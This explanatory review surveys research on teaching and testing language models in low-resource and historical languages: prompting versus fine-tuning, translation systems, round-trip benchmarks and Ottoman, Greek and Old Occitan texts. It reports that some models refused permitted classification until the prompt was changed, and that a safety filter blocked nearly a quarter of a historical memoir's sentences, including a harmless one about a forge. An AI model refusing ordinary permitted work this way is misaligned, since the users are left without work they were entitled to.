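Sorting sentences by topic is easier than translating them, and the task allows a direct comparison of prompting with fine-tuning. In *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) tested three small models (DeepSeek with 7 billion weights, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion) on the SIB-200 topic test in 20 languages. They picked the languages that the models predicted worst compared with English. Five of these languages have scripts that are rare online.

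They gave the models four kinds of help:

- **A translated sentence.** The prompt includes one sentence in the language and its English translation, but no topic label. Search software picks the training sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the one to be classified.
- **Word translations.** The prompt gives an English translation for each word of the sentence.
- **Labelled examples.** The prompt includes a few sentences in the language with their topics.
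- **Fine-tuning on all 701 labelled sentences.** The team used IA3, which freezes the model and learns only multipliers for some of its internal signals. In early trials, IA3 worked better than LoRA.

The table gives DeepSeek's accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives that of the n-gram network from the original SIB-200 study. Always choosing the most common topic would score 25%.

| Language | No help | Translated sentence | Word translations | Labelled examples | Fine-tuned | N-gram network |
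|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santali | 17.2 | 45.6 | – | 35.8 | 24.0 | **55.6** |
| N'Ko | 13.7 | 43.6 | – | 45.1 | 32.3 | **70.3** |
| Tamasheq (Tifinagh) | 11.8 | 46.6 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 30.9 | **52.1** |
| Dzongkha | 12.8 | 27.9 | 62.3 | 22.5 | 49.5 | **71.7** |
| Tigrinya | 18.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 38.7 | 45.6 | **57.0** |
| Nuer | 25.0 | 36.8 | 41.2 | 37.3 | 56.9 | **57.6** |
| Luo | 28.9 | 53.9 | 50.0 | 51.5 | **65.2** | 62.3 |
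| Tajik | 42.2 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 52.9 | **69.6** | 67.0 |
| Kazakh | 56.9 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 60.3 | **76.5** | 63.4 |
| English | 82.8 | – | – | – | **92.6** | 59.9 |

Santali and N'Ko have no valid scores for word translations. Li and colleagues used NLLB as a dictionary, but it does not work for these two languages, so they instead matched the words of each test sentence with those of its own English translation. This may have put the correct translation into the prompt. They warn about this in a footnote and leave these results out when they compare methods.

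A translated sentence raised DeepSeek's accuracy by an average of 23 points in the ten languages where it had scored below 30%, and by 7 points in the other ten. Fine-tuning worked best in most languages the model already had some grasp of. In Santali, N'Ko and Tamasheq, the fine-tuned model quickly overfitted, memorising the training sentences without getting better at new ones.

The scores for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 follow much the same pattern, but some of them must be wrong. With a translated sentence in the prompt, the two models' printed scores are identical to three decimal places in all 20 languages, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other.

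The translated sentence probably doesn't teach the model any of the language, either. When the team picked the sentence at random, DeepSeek did worse than with no help in 13 of the 20 languages. The gain came entirely from choosing a similar sentence, and SIB-200's sentences come from a few hundred articles, so a similar sentence often has the same topic. The model can read that sentence's English translation and answer with its topic, without understanding any N'Ko. The gzip classifier worked in a similar way, by copying the label of the nearest neighbour.

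Reading comprehension is a better test of this, because similar passages in the prompt do not contain the answer to the question. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 on Belebele in 11 of the languages, with three similar passages and their translations in the prompt. In Tigrinya, its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.0%, while random guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning on 600 questions left it at 27.1%. In Basque, which the model had learned much better, the passages made almost no difference, but fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 41.5% to 62.3%.

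Excluding invalid scores, the n-gram network beat everything Li and colleagues tried with DeepSeek in the five languages with rare scripts. For some of these languages, fine-tuning a different model worked better. In Santali, Gemma 2 scored 33% without help and 61% after fine-tuning, compared with 56% for the n-gram network.

The prompt method also requires a lot of translation. Each prompt needs only one translated sentence, but the software chose it from 701, all of which someone has to translate. Anyone with those English translations could instead label them by topic and train a word-count classifier.

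Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 refused to classify sentences in N'Ko and Santali, replying that they did not recognise the language, until the team added "without explanations" to the prompt. This makes it more likely that GPT-4's score of zero in Santali in 2023 came from refusals. Moving the instructions from before a labelled N'Ko example to after it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 30% to 42%.

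### More text for African languages

Continued pretraining lets a model learn from much more text than a prompt can hold. Adelani and colleagues compared several versions of XLM-R that had received continued pretraining for African languages. They fine-tuned each version on the 701 labelled sentences in the test language, as they had done with the original XLM-R.

| Model | Atlantic-Congo (34) | Afro-Asiatic (12) | Nilotic (5) | Mande (3) | All 56 languages |
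|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram network | 61.3 | 59.6 | 58.6 | **61.7** | 60.6 |
| XLM-R | 57.9 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 40.2 | 59.2 |
| AfroXLMR | 70.8 | 69.2 | 55.7 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| AfroXLMR-61 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 57.2 | 44.8 | 70.7 |
| AfroXLMR-76 | **78.2** | **69.9** | **63.6** | 50.1 | **74.1** |

The last column also includes one Austronesian and one Indo-European language. AfriBERTa, a smaller model pretrained on only a gigabyte of text in African languages, averaged 55.4%, below the n-gram network.

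AfroXLMR, which was further trained on text in 17 African languages, still scored below the n-gram network in Nilotic and Mande languages. AfroXLMR-76 scored below it only in Mande, because of its 22% score in N'Ko, whose script the tokeniser lacks. In the other two Mande languages, Bambara and Dyula, AfroXLMR-76 averaged about 64%, compared with 57% for the n-gram network.

AfroXLMR-61 was trained on 17 gigabytes of text in 61 languages, each with at least 10 megabytes. For some of these languages, the text was almost all religious. For AfroXLMR-76, the team used NLLB to translate more than 600,000 sentences of English news commentary into 34 languages that had little text or only religious text. Accuracy on SIB-200 rose by about 6 points in the Nilotic languages and 5 in the Mande ones. The additional text may have helped, but so may its subject matter, since news is much closer to SIB-200's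 topics than scripture is.

These scores may be inflated because the corpus for AfroXLMR-61 included Flores-200, the source of SIB-200's sentences. Flores-200's makers have released only two of its three parts, and SIB-200 uses both. AfroXLMR-61 and AfroXLMR-76 had therefore probably seen many of the test sentences during pretraining, though without the topic labels.

Machine-translated text can also carry over English phrasing and the translator's mistakes. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, measured what models learn from such text by training small ones, with 124 to 774 million weights, from scratch on English text machine-translated into Indonesian or Tamil. They then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

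The largest Indonesian model got 49.7% right, no better than guessing, after training on translated text alone. A further round of training on a billion tokens of genuine Indonesian raised its score to 54.5%, still below the 57.4% of a model trained only on 4.3 billion genuine tokens. Translated text was more useful in Tamil. The model trained on it scored 62.8%, then 72.8% after a further 2.5 billion tokens of genuine Tamil, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on 5 billion genuine tokens. Most African languages have far less than a billion tokens online, so these results do not show how well the method works with a few megabytes of text.

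Machine translation also requires a system that already covers the language. NLLB does not cover N'Ko, the language that most needed the text, so it could not have produced any.

### Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages

The largest attempt to add languages to existing models is a family of translation systems from Meta. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes extending Llama 3 to more than 1,600 languages, eight times as many as NLLB covers.

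The developers combined large public collections of multilingual text with three kinds of new data. Human translators produced sentences in 108 languages with extremely few resources. Software searched large text collections for sentences that are translations of each other. The third kind was back-translation, in which a model translates real text in a small language into English, and the developers then train on the pair in the opposite direction, from English into the small language. The English may contain mistakes, but the text the model learns to write is genuine.

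Back-translation needs a reasonably good model to start with. When Aycock and colleagues tried one round of it with NLLB, the score for translating into Kalamang fell from 34.2 to 32.0, though the score for translating from Kalamang into English rose from 28.6 to 31.6. They attribute the drop to errors in the first model's translations.

Meta's team first enlarged the vocabulary to 256,000 entries, about twice the size of Llama 3's, and improved how the tokeniser splits neglected scripts. They continued pretraining on the multilingual text, then trained the model to translate, first on example translations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. When the system translates a sentence, it can search a collection for similar translated sentences and add them to the prompt, much as in the Kalamang and SIB-200 experiments. A second version keeps NLLB's design, in which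 one network reads the source text and another writes the translation, and bases the reading network on Llama 3.

The resulting models have between 1 and 8 billion weights and translate as well as or better than a general language model with 70 billion. Alastruey and colleagues conclude that specialised training is a more reliable way to get good translation than increasing a model's size. The comparison supports this, but the larger model can also do many things that the small ones were not trained for.

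By their measure, the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well rose from about 200 to over 400. The systems have some useful ability to translate from all 1,600 languages, but into only about 1,200. The test text for most of these languages is the Bible, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the systems would translate a news report or a medical leaflet.

### Reading a language and writing it

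The gap between translating out of a language and into it is larger in general models. Alastruey and colleagues had models translate Bible verses from English into 1,560 languages. Many general models could make sense of a language when translating out of it, but their translations into it often bore no resemblance to the correct ones.

Reading should be easier than writing because a model translating Guarani into English can recognise half the words, guess the rest from context and write in fluent English. To translate into Guarani, it has to produce every word itself, with the right spelling and endings. The scores from Aycock and colleagues fit this. Gemini without any help scored 41.3 on chrF++ from Guarani into English and 26.6 in the other direction, but chrF++ scores in different output languages aren't strictly comparable, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

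*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested newer models by having each translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the final English text with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passed if it kept at least 80 of 100 points, so a single critical error failed it.

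| Texts that passed (%) | Three chains of well-covered languages | Three chains of medium coverage | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **97.0** | **94.7** | **78.5** | **40.0** |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 89.8 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 72.7 | 52.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

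The Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 figures are for the versions that reason before answering. Most of the 22 models and versions in the study passed fewer than 10% of the texts on both low-resource chains.

The difference between reading and writing is clearest in Gemma 3. It identified the right topic for 74% of sentences in 14 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, but only 2% of texts survived translation through its chain of African languages. Chain length is not the main cause, because 68.5% of texts survived its four-language chain through Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish and Persian.

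A round trip doesn't show whether meaning was lost in writing the Quechua or in reading it back, because the same model does both. A pass doesn't prove that the Quechua was good either, since a model could write Quechua full of Spanish words and easily turn it back into Spanish. The one-way tests by Alastruey and colleagues are better evidence that writing is the main weakness, and the round trips show that the weakness persists in much newer models.

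In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) found that 19 models, given no examples, also translated poorly between English and 43 languages of Ghana. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 29.2 on a version of chrF that counts words as well, as chrF++ does. That is lower than the 34.4 that the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored in Kalamang with a grammar book, but the comparison is rough because the test sentences were different.

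Coverage does not explain all of the Ghanaian results. Siwu, a small language, had the highest average score across models, ahead of Twi, which has a much larger presence online. The test sentences are Bible verses, so the scores may also depend on how literally each Bible was translated or whether that translation was in a model's training data.

### Why a few hundred labels cannot supply a language

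Gokceoglu and colleagues adapted Llama-2 to Ottoman by training LoRA matrices on a few hundred labelled articles. Training on so few articles can teach a model a task, but the articles contain very little information about a language.

A model learning to predict the next token gets a training signal from every token, whereas a model learning to predict a label gets only one per text. SIB-200 has seven topic labels, which would each carry log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits if they were equally common. Some are more common than others, so the average is about 2.7 bits. The 701 training labels therefore carry about 1,900 bits, or 240 bytes, which is as much as two or three typed sentences. The Ottoman literary-type task had about 304 training texts and three labels, with two-thirds of the texts labeled "poem", so its training labels carry about 50 bytes in total. The texts contain far more information,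 but training rewards the model only for learning what helps it predict the labels.

The 701 sentences contain perhaps 15,000 words. That is enough to learn that certain words go with certain topics, as a bag-of-words classifier does, but far too little to learn what most words mean or how sentences work. XLM-R usually needed roughly 15 million words of a language in pretraining to classify topics well.

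LoRA adds a second restriction. For an input x, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b, a frozen matrix W and two thin matrices A and B of width 8 produce

output = Wx + B(Ax)

A reduces the 4,096 numbers to 8, and B maps these 8 to the output. Training can therefore change what the layer does with x only through eight combinations of the numbers in x. This works well if x already differs between a poem and a novel, because the matrices only have to amplify the difference. If the frozen layers below have turned the Ottoman words into something close to noise, the matrices have little to amplify.

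The shortage of information seems to matter more than the restriction. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned all of XLM-R's weights, but it did no better than the majority-class baseline in N'Ko and Santali. Continued pretraining nearly doubled its score in Kinyarwanda, with the same labels and tokeniser.

Li and colleagues report similar results. Fine-tuning on 701 labels raised DeepSeek from 83% to 93% in English, where it only had to learn how the annotators separated topics. In Santali, the same number of labels raised it from 17% to 24%, still below the majority-class baseline. The tokeniser splits both Santali and Tigrinya almost entirely into bytes, but DeepSeek predicted Tigrinya text better before fine-tuning and gained 27 points from it.

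Dzongkha is the main exception. Fine-tuning raised all three models from about 13% to between 50% and 68%. The n-gram network scored 72%, so the models may have learned only which Dzongkha words go with which topic. Models can learn that from labels if the tokeniser keeps the words recognisable, and Llama 3.2's tokeniser handles Dzongkha better than Tigrinya. Li and colleagues did not test reading comprehension in Dzongkha, so it is unknown whether the models learned anything more.

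Translated sentences contain much more information than labels, since the model has to predict every word of the translation, but 1,200 of them are still not enough to teach it a language well. Aycock and colleagues used LoRA to train the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on the Kalamang book's examples. The trained model scored 18.5 when translating into Kalamang, far better than the 2.7 of the chat version without this training but well below the 34.2 of NLLB trained on the same sentences. When the team also put similar examples from the training set into the prompt, the trained Llama's score rose to 24.6. If it had learned the sentences properly, seeing them again should have made much less difference.

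NLLB's advantage probably comes from its pretraining, because Meta built it to translate 200 languages. Llama 3.1 was trained mostly on English, and a few hundred or a thousand examples do not change that.

For Ottoman, the periodicals could have served as plain text for continued pretraining before the LoRA step. But they contain only about an eighth of the text that XLM-R usually needed for a language, and Llama-2's training data included far less Turkish, Arabic and Persian than XLM-R's did.

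## Newer models on historical languages

Nobody appears to have rerun the Ottoman classification tasks of Gokceoglu and colleagues on a newer model, so it is unknown whether naive Bayes would still perform best. Two later studies tested newer models on Ottoman texts, one on court records and one on a memoir, but both used Latin transcriptions, whereas the periodicals are in Arabic script. Other evidence comes from tests on Greek, Syriac, Old Occitan and a few other historical languages.

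### Court records from Istanbul

*Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*, published in November 2026, comes closest to a rerun. Three annotators with degrees in history or Turkish philology read 440 records and marked whether each expressed individualism, collectivism or honour. Seven open models then answered the same yes-or-no questions, first without examples and then with a few.

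The team compared the prompted models with much smaller encoders, two of which it had trained further on Ottoman records. The encoders ranked each record by how closely its embedding matched those of sentences describing the concept. Like the models prompted without examples, the encoders used none of the annotators' labels.

The prompted models' scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on records with the label and on records without it. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50. The encoders' scores show how often they ranked a record with the label above one without it, and random guessing also scores 50. The two measures are only roughly comparable.

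| | Individualism | Collectivism | Honour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk (modern Turkish) | 71.2 | 62.7 | 34.9 |
| BERTurk, adapted to Ottoman | 54.1 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| XLM-R, adapted to Ottoman | 42.4 | 72.7 | **68.7** |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no examples | 56.0 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a few examples | 68.2 | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B), no examples | 51.2 | **74.0** | 66.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B), a few examples | **83.3** | 63.2 | 60.2 |

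Qwen 3.8 did no better than guessing on individualism until it was given a few examples, which raised its score to 83%. A few examples cannot have taught it Ottoman, so it could probably already read the records but lacked the annotators' idea of individualism. The annotators had found individualism in 84% of the records. On the other two concepts, the examples made both models worse.

The labels for those concepts are weaker evidence. Only 31 records express honour, so the prompted models' scores have a margin of error of about nine points either way. On collectivism, one annotator marked 205 records as expressing it, while the other two marked 29 and 73.

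The comparison does not include a word-count classifier, although the 440 labelled records would have been enough to train one for individualism. Such a classifier might have done well, because court records are full of fixed formulas. The ten records that the adapted BERTurk ranked highest for individualism were all deeds freeing slaves.

In another of the team's tests, a model had to find which of 5,272 records matched an expert's one-sentence summary. EmbeddingGemma-2, a general embedding model, ranked the right record first 45% of the time. After further training on Ottoman, using about 43,000 pairs of summaries and records, it did so 92% of the time. It may partly be matching names, since the summaries name the main people in each case.

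### An Ottoman memoir in English

Tekgürler's translation study used the memoir that Osman Agha completed in 1724 about his 11 years of captivity in Austria. Software matched 755 sentences from a Latin-script transliteration with their counterparts in a published English translation. Eleven systems translated the Ottoman sentences, and Tekgürler compared the results with the published English using chrF, which compares runs of characters, and BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words. Both have a maximum score of 100.

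| System | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | **9.7** | **40.3** |
| Gemini 1.5 | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.1 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 6.9 | 35.1 |
| OpusMT, fine-tuned | 3.9 | 24.2 |
| OpusMT | 2.8 | 19.4 |

OpusMT is a small translation model for modern Turkish. Tekgürler fine-tuned it on Turkish novels and a handful of Ottoman works with English translations, but it still performed far worse than the large models. This differs from the 2024 classification tasks, where small specialised models outperformed large ones.

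A BLEU score below 10 is a poor guide to quality when there is only one reference translation. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had experts grade translations of the Greek physician Galen. One passage translated by GPT-5 scored 95.7 out of 100 with the experts but only 9.1 on BLEU. Badly matched sentences may also have lowered the memoir's scores, because the English version has twice as many sentences as the transliteration.

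Tekgürler calls the large models' output acceptable as a first draft but did not count the mistakes. The study is mainly about the sentences that Gemini 1.5 Pro did not translate at all. Google's safety filter blocked 174 of the 755 sentences, or 23%, even after a second attempt. It also blocked 19% of the sentences in a German translation of the same memoir, so the violence and sex in the story probably triggered it more than the language did.

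In at least one case, the language did matter. The filter rated a sentence about a blacksmith's workshop as sexually explicit, probably because it contains *kerhâne*, which means a place of work in Ottoman but a brothel in modern Turkish. With the filter off, Gemini used the context to translate the word correctly as "forge", which the filter apparently could not do.

### Published translations in the training data

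Osman Agha's memoir came out in German in 1954, later in modern Turkish, in Latin transliteration in 2020 and in English in 2021. Any of these could have been in the training data. Tekgürler points out that no publication contains both the original and a translation, so a model probably never processed them side by side.

Even without matched sentences, a model that has learned the English book well can recognise an episode from a few names and fill in the rest from memory. Its score would then overstate how well it would translate an unpublished manuscript, which is the case historians care about. The low BLEU scores make it unlikely that the models reproduced the published English at length, but a model could still have known the story from the German or Turkish version and guessed the meaning of difficult sentences.

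The effect can be large where researchers can measure it. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) examined networks that were trained on known data to translate ancient Egyptian. In the public test set, 32% of the reference translations also occurred in the training data, partly because Egyptian texts repeat formulas. The networks scored 29 to 47 BLEU points higher on these items than on the others. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because formulas may be easier to translate anyway and only 34 test items remained after the clean-up.

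Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of GPT-5 or Gemini in this way. Zainaldin and colleagues instead compared two works by Galen. *On Mixtures* has two recent English translations, while his book on compound drugs has none. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated ten passages of about 215 words from each work. Experts graded the translations without knowing which model had written them. They used the same penalties for errors as in the round-trip tests, adjusted for length.

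The average score was 95.2 for *On Mixtures* and 79.9 for the drug book. Most of the gap comes from two passages of the drug book that are full of minerals and plants, although one would also expect a gap if the models remembered the published translations. Without those two passages, the drug book's average was 91.4. GPT-5 scored zero on one of them, and Gemini scored 66.

Rare words are a better explanation for these failures. Zainaldin and colleagues measured the share of words in each passage that occur fewer than 50 times in a Greek corpus of 10 million words. The share was 41% and 43% in the two worst passages, and no higher than 24% in any other. Many of the words the models got wrong have an undisputed English equivalent, so an expert would have had no trouble with them.

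There is also some sign that the models memorised phrases from the published translations of *On Mixtures*. Even without the hardest passages, BLEU was 47% lower for the drug book than for *On Mixtures*, although the experts' grades were almost the same. But *On Mixtures* had two reference translations and the drug book only one, and a second reference automatically raises BLEU.

Leakage would also be a problem in reruns of the Ottoman classification tasks. The periodicals and their labels have been online since 2024, so they may be in the training data of later models. A fair rerun would need newly digitised articles.

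### Greek, Armenian, Georgian and Syriac

*Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages* (Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero, 2026) reports a more favourable result for large models. It tested models on texts in Ancient Greek, Classical Armenian, Old Georgian and Syriac, written between the 4th and 15th centuries. For every word, a model had to give the dictionary form and the part of speech, such as noun or verb. The prompts contained either no examples or up to 500 labelled words.

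The comparison model was PIE, a small network that processes words letter by letter and is not pretrained on any language. The team trained it on up to 5,000 labelled words per language. The table gives percentage accuracy on about 300 words from a text not used in training.

| | Dictionary form: PIE, 5,000 words | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 500 words | Part of speech: PIE, 5,000 words | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 500 words |
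|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.3 | 89.1 | **94.2** | 47.6 | 81.1 | **93.7** |
| Armenian | 59.8 | 67.0 | **76.1** | 46.1 | 78.1 | **87.1** |
| Georgian | 48.5 | 66.1 | **74.2** | 56.1 | 75.4 | **84.2** |
| Syriac | 25.0 | 25.4 | **64.1** | 51.8 | 39.6 | **71.1** |

With 500 labelled words in the prompt, GPT-4o beat PIE everywhere, although PIE had ten times as many. Mistral Large, an open model, did slightly better than GPT-4o on parts of speech in Georgian (86.9%) and Syriac (72.8%). Without examples, GPT-4o lost to PIE only in Syriac, but the weaker models lost more often, and in Armenian all four of them got fewer dictionary forms right than PIE.

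Some of these losses come from the format of the answers. The smaller GPT-4o-mini found the dictionary form of 17% of the Greek words without examples and 77% with five. Five examples are too few to teach a model Greek, but they can show it what the answer should look like. Syriac is especially awkward because almost half of its written words combine several units, such as a preposition and a noun, which the models had to split with a special symbol. When they misplaced the symbol, their tables often became misaligned.

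PIE was also a weak baseline. In earlier work with larger corpora, the same kind of network got over 91% of dictionary forms and 92% of parts of speech right in Armenian, Georgian and Syriac. Here it did not fully learn even the vocabulary in its training text. In Greek, 63% of the test words have a dictionary form that occurs in that text, but PIE got only 45% right. The study is good evidence that prompting beats training a network from scratch on a few thousand words, but weak evidence about languages with larger labelled collections.

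Where such collections exist, models trained on them can still do better. Zhang and Colavizza (2025), in *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Model*, prompted DeepSeek-V3 to find names in texts from the 18th to 20th centuries, mostly newspapers, in German, French, English, Swedish and Finnish. It did reasonably well but fell short of models trained on labelled texts of the same kind. None of these languages is poorly covered, so missing pretraining text is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

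### Old Occitan

Old Occitan, the language of the troubadours, was used in southern France and neighbouring regions from the 11th to the 16th century. In *Modern Models, Medieval Texts*, Schöffel, Wiedner and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on labelling parts of speech in two 14th-century Old Occitan texts. One is a saint's life, which they transcribed from a manuscript that no edition had used before. The other is a treatise on surgery, available online in an edited version since 2015.

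Old Occitan had no fixed spelling, so a form that a model has learned may not appear again. The manuscript has *homps* for "man", while the standard dictionary lists *ome*, *om*, *omen*, *omne*, *hom* and *home*. The treatise has at least five spellings of one Arabic surgical term.

The best model was Phi-4, with 14 billion weights. Without examples, it labelled 75% of the words correctly in the saint's life and 84% in the treatise. A small tagger trained on modern Occitan got 66% and 80%. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, got 65% and 70%. Explaining the spelling variation in the prompt lowered Phi-4's score on the saint's life by two points and Mistral's by six.

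Schöffel and colleagues conclude that all the models struggle with the irregular language. One error in every four words is too many for most linguistic work. But Phi-4 beat the specialised tagger on both texts, which they attribute to its training on related languages. For instance, Phi-4 rewrote *ancian* ("elderly") as the Catalan *ancià* and labelled it correctly, while Mistral kept the original spelling and got it wrong. The rewriting is also a problem, because Phi-4 changed about 15% of the words in the saint's life and left out another 7%.

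Publication doesn't explain why the treatise was easier. If Phi-4 had known the published text, it should have improved more than the tagger from the manuscript to the treatise. But the tagger, which was trained on modern Occitan, improved by 14 points and Phi-4 by 9. Spelling is the more likely cause, though the two texts also differ in subject and vocabulary. The team did not test the manuscript with regularised spelling, which would have shown whether spelling was the cause.

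### Indirect coverage

None of these languages has everyday speakers who write new web pages, but a model may still have been trained on a lot of relevant text. Much of this text is missing from counts by language, because an English article that quotes and translates a line of Greek counts as English, even though a model can learn a little Greek from it. In the Kalamang experiments, translated examples like these were the most useful part of the grammar book.

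Ancient Greek has nearly every form of indirect coverage. Scholars have edited its literature for centuries, mostly with standardised spelling, and open collections such as the Perseus Digital Library put much of it online with translations. Even without many technical works, the corpus that Zainaldin and colleagues used has 10 million words, not far below the roughly 15 million that XLM-R usually needed for topic classification. Modern Greek also uses the same alphabet. Except in lists of rare drugs, an untranslated Greek text therefore consists largely of words and spellings that were in a model's training data.

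Modern descendants can also mislead models. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues found that the models tended to write Classical Armenian words in modern reformed spelling, which counts as an error. The difference in vocabulary is larger for Ottoman. *Turkronicles* (2024) extracted 8,647 newly coined Turkish words and their old counterparts from an official 1935 guide. The guide was meant to connect the two vocabularies, so this count roughly measures how much a model trained only on modern Turkish would miss.

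Old Occitan is closely related to French, Catalan and modern Occitan, but few Old Occitan texts are online. Editors can help a model by regularising spelling in the texts they publish, but a newly transcribed manuscript still has all its irregularities. A model can recognise words through related words in other languages, as Phi-4 did, but its training data contains too little Old Occitan for it to learn which variants are common. Historical Italian is easier in this respect because much of its vocabulary is still in use.

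Sumerian has no known relatives, so models can learn it only from scholars' work. *SumTablets* (2026) collects transliterations of 91,606 clay tablets and trains XLM-R to produce them from cuneiform signs, but does not test whether models can do this without this training. Akkadian was also written in cuneiform. In *Evaluating the Performance of Transformers in Translating Low-Resource Languages through Akkadian*, Jones and Mitkov (2025) found that fine-tuned large models translate it well but are less cost-efficient than small translation models.

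Even a large collection may cover only some kinds of text. *TabletCraft* (2026), which trains an Akkadian translation model on 58,000 sentence pairs, notes that systems trained on royal inscriptions do much worse on commercial letters. Giving them large dictionaries does not solve the problem.

How much Ottoman a model could have seen in training depends on the script. The Istanbul court registers alone provide 11.5 million words in Latin transcription on a public website, more than six times as many as the periodicals, and a model could have learned a good deal of Ottoman legal language from them. In Arabic script, much of the periodicals' text existed only on paper before Gokceoglu and colleagues scanned it. A model that has learned *edebiyat* from Turkish pages still has to connect it with six Arabic letters, and the texts it could learn this from, which give both spellings side by side,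 are mostly dictionaries and textbooks.
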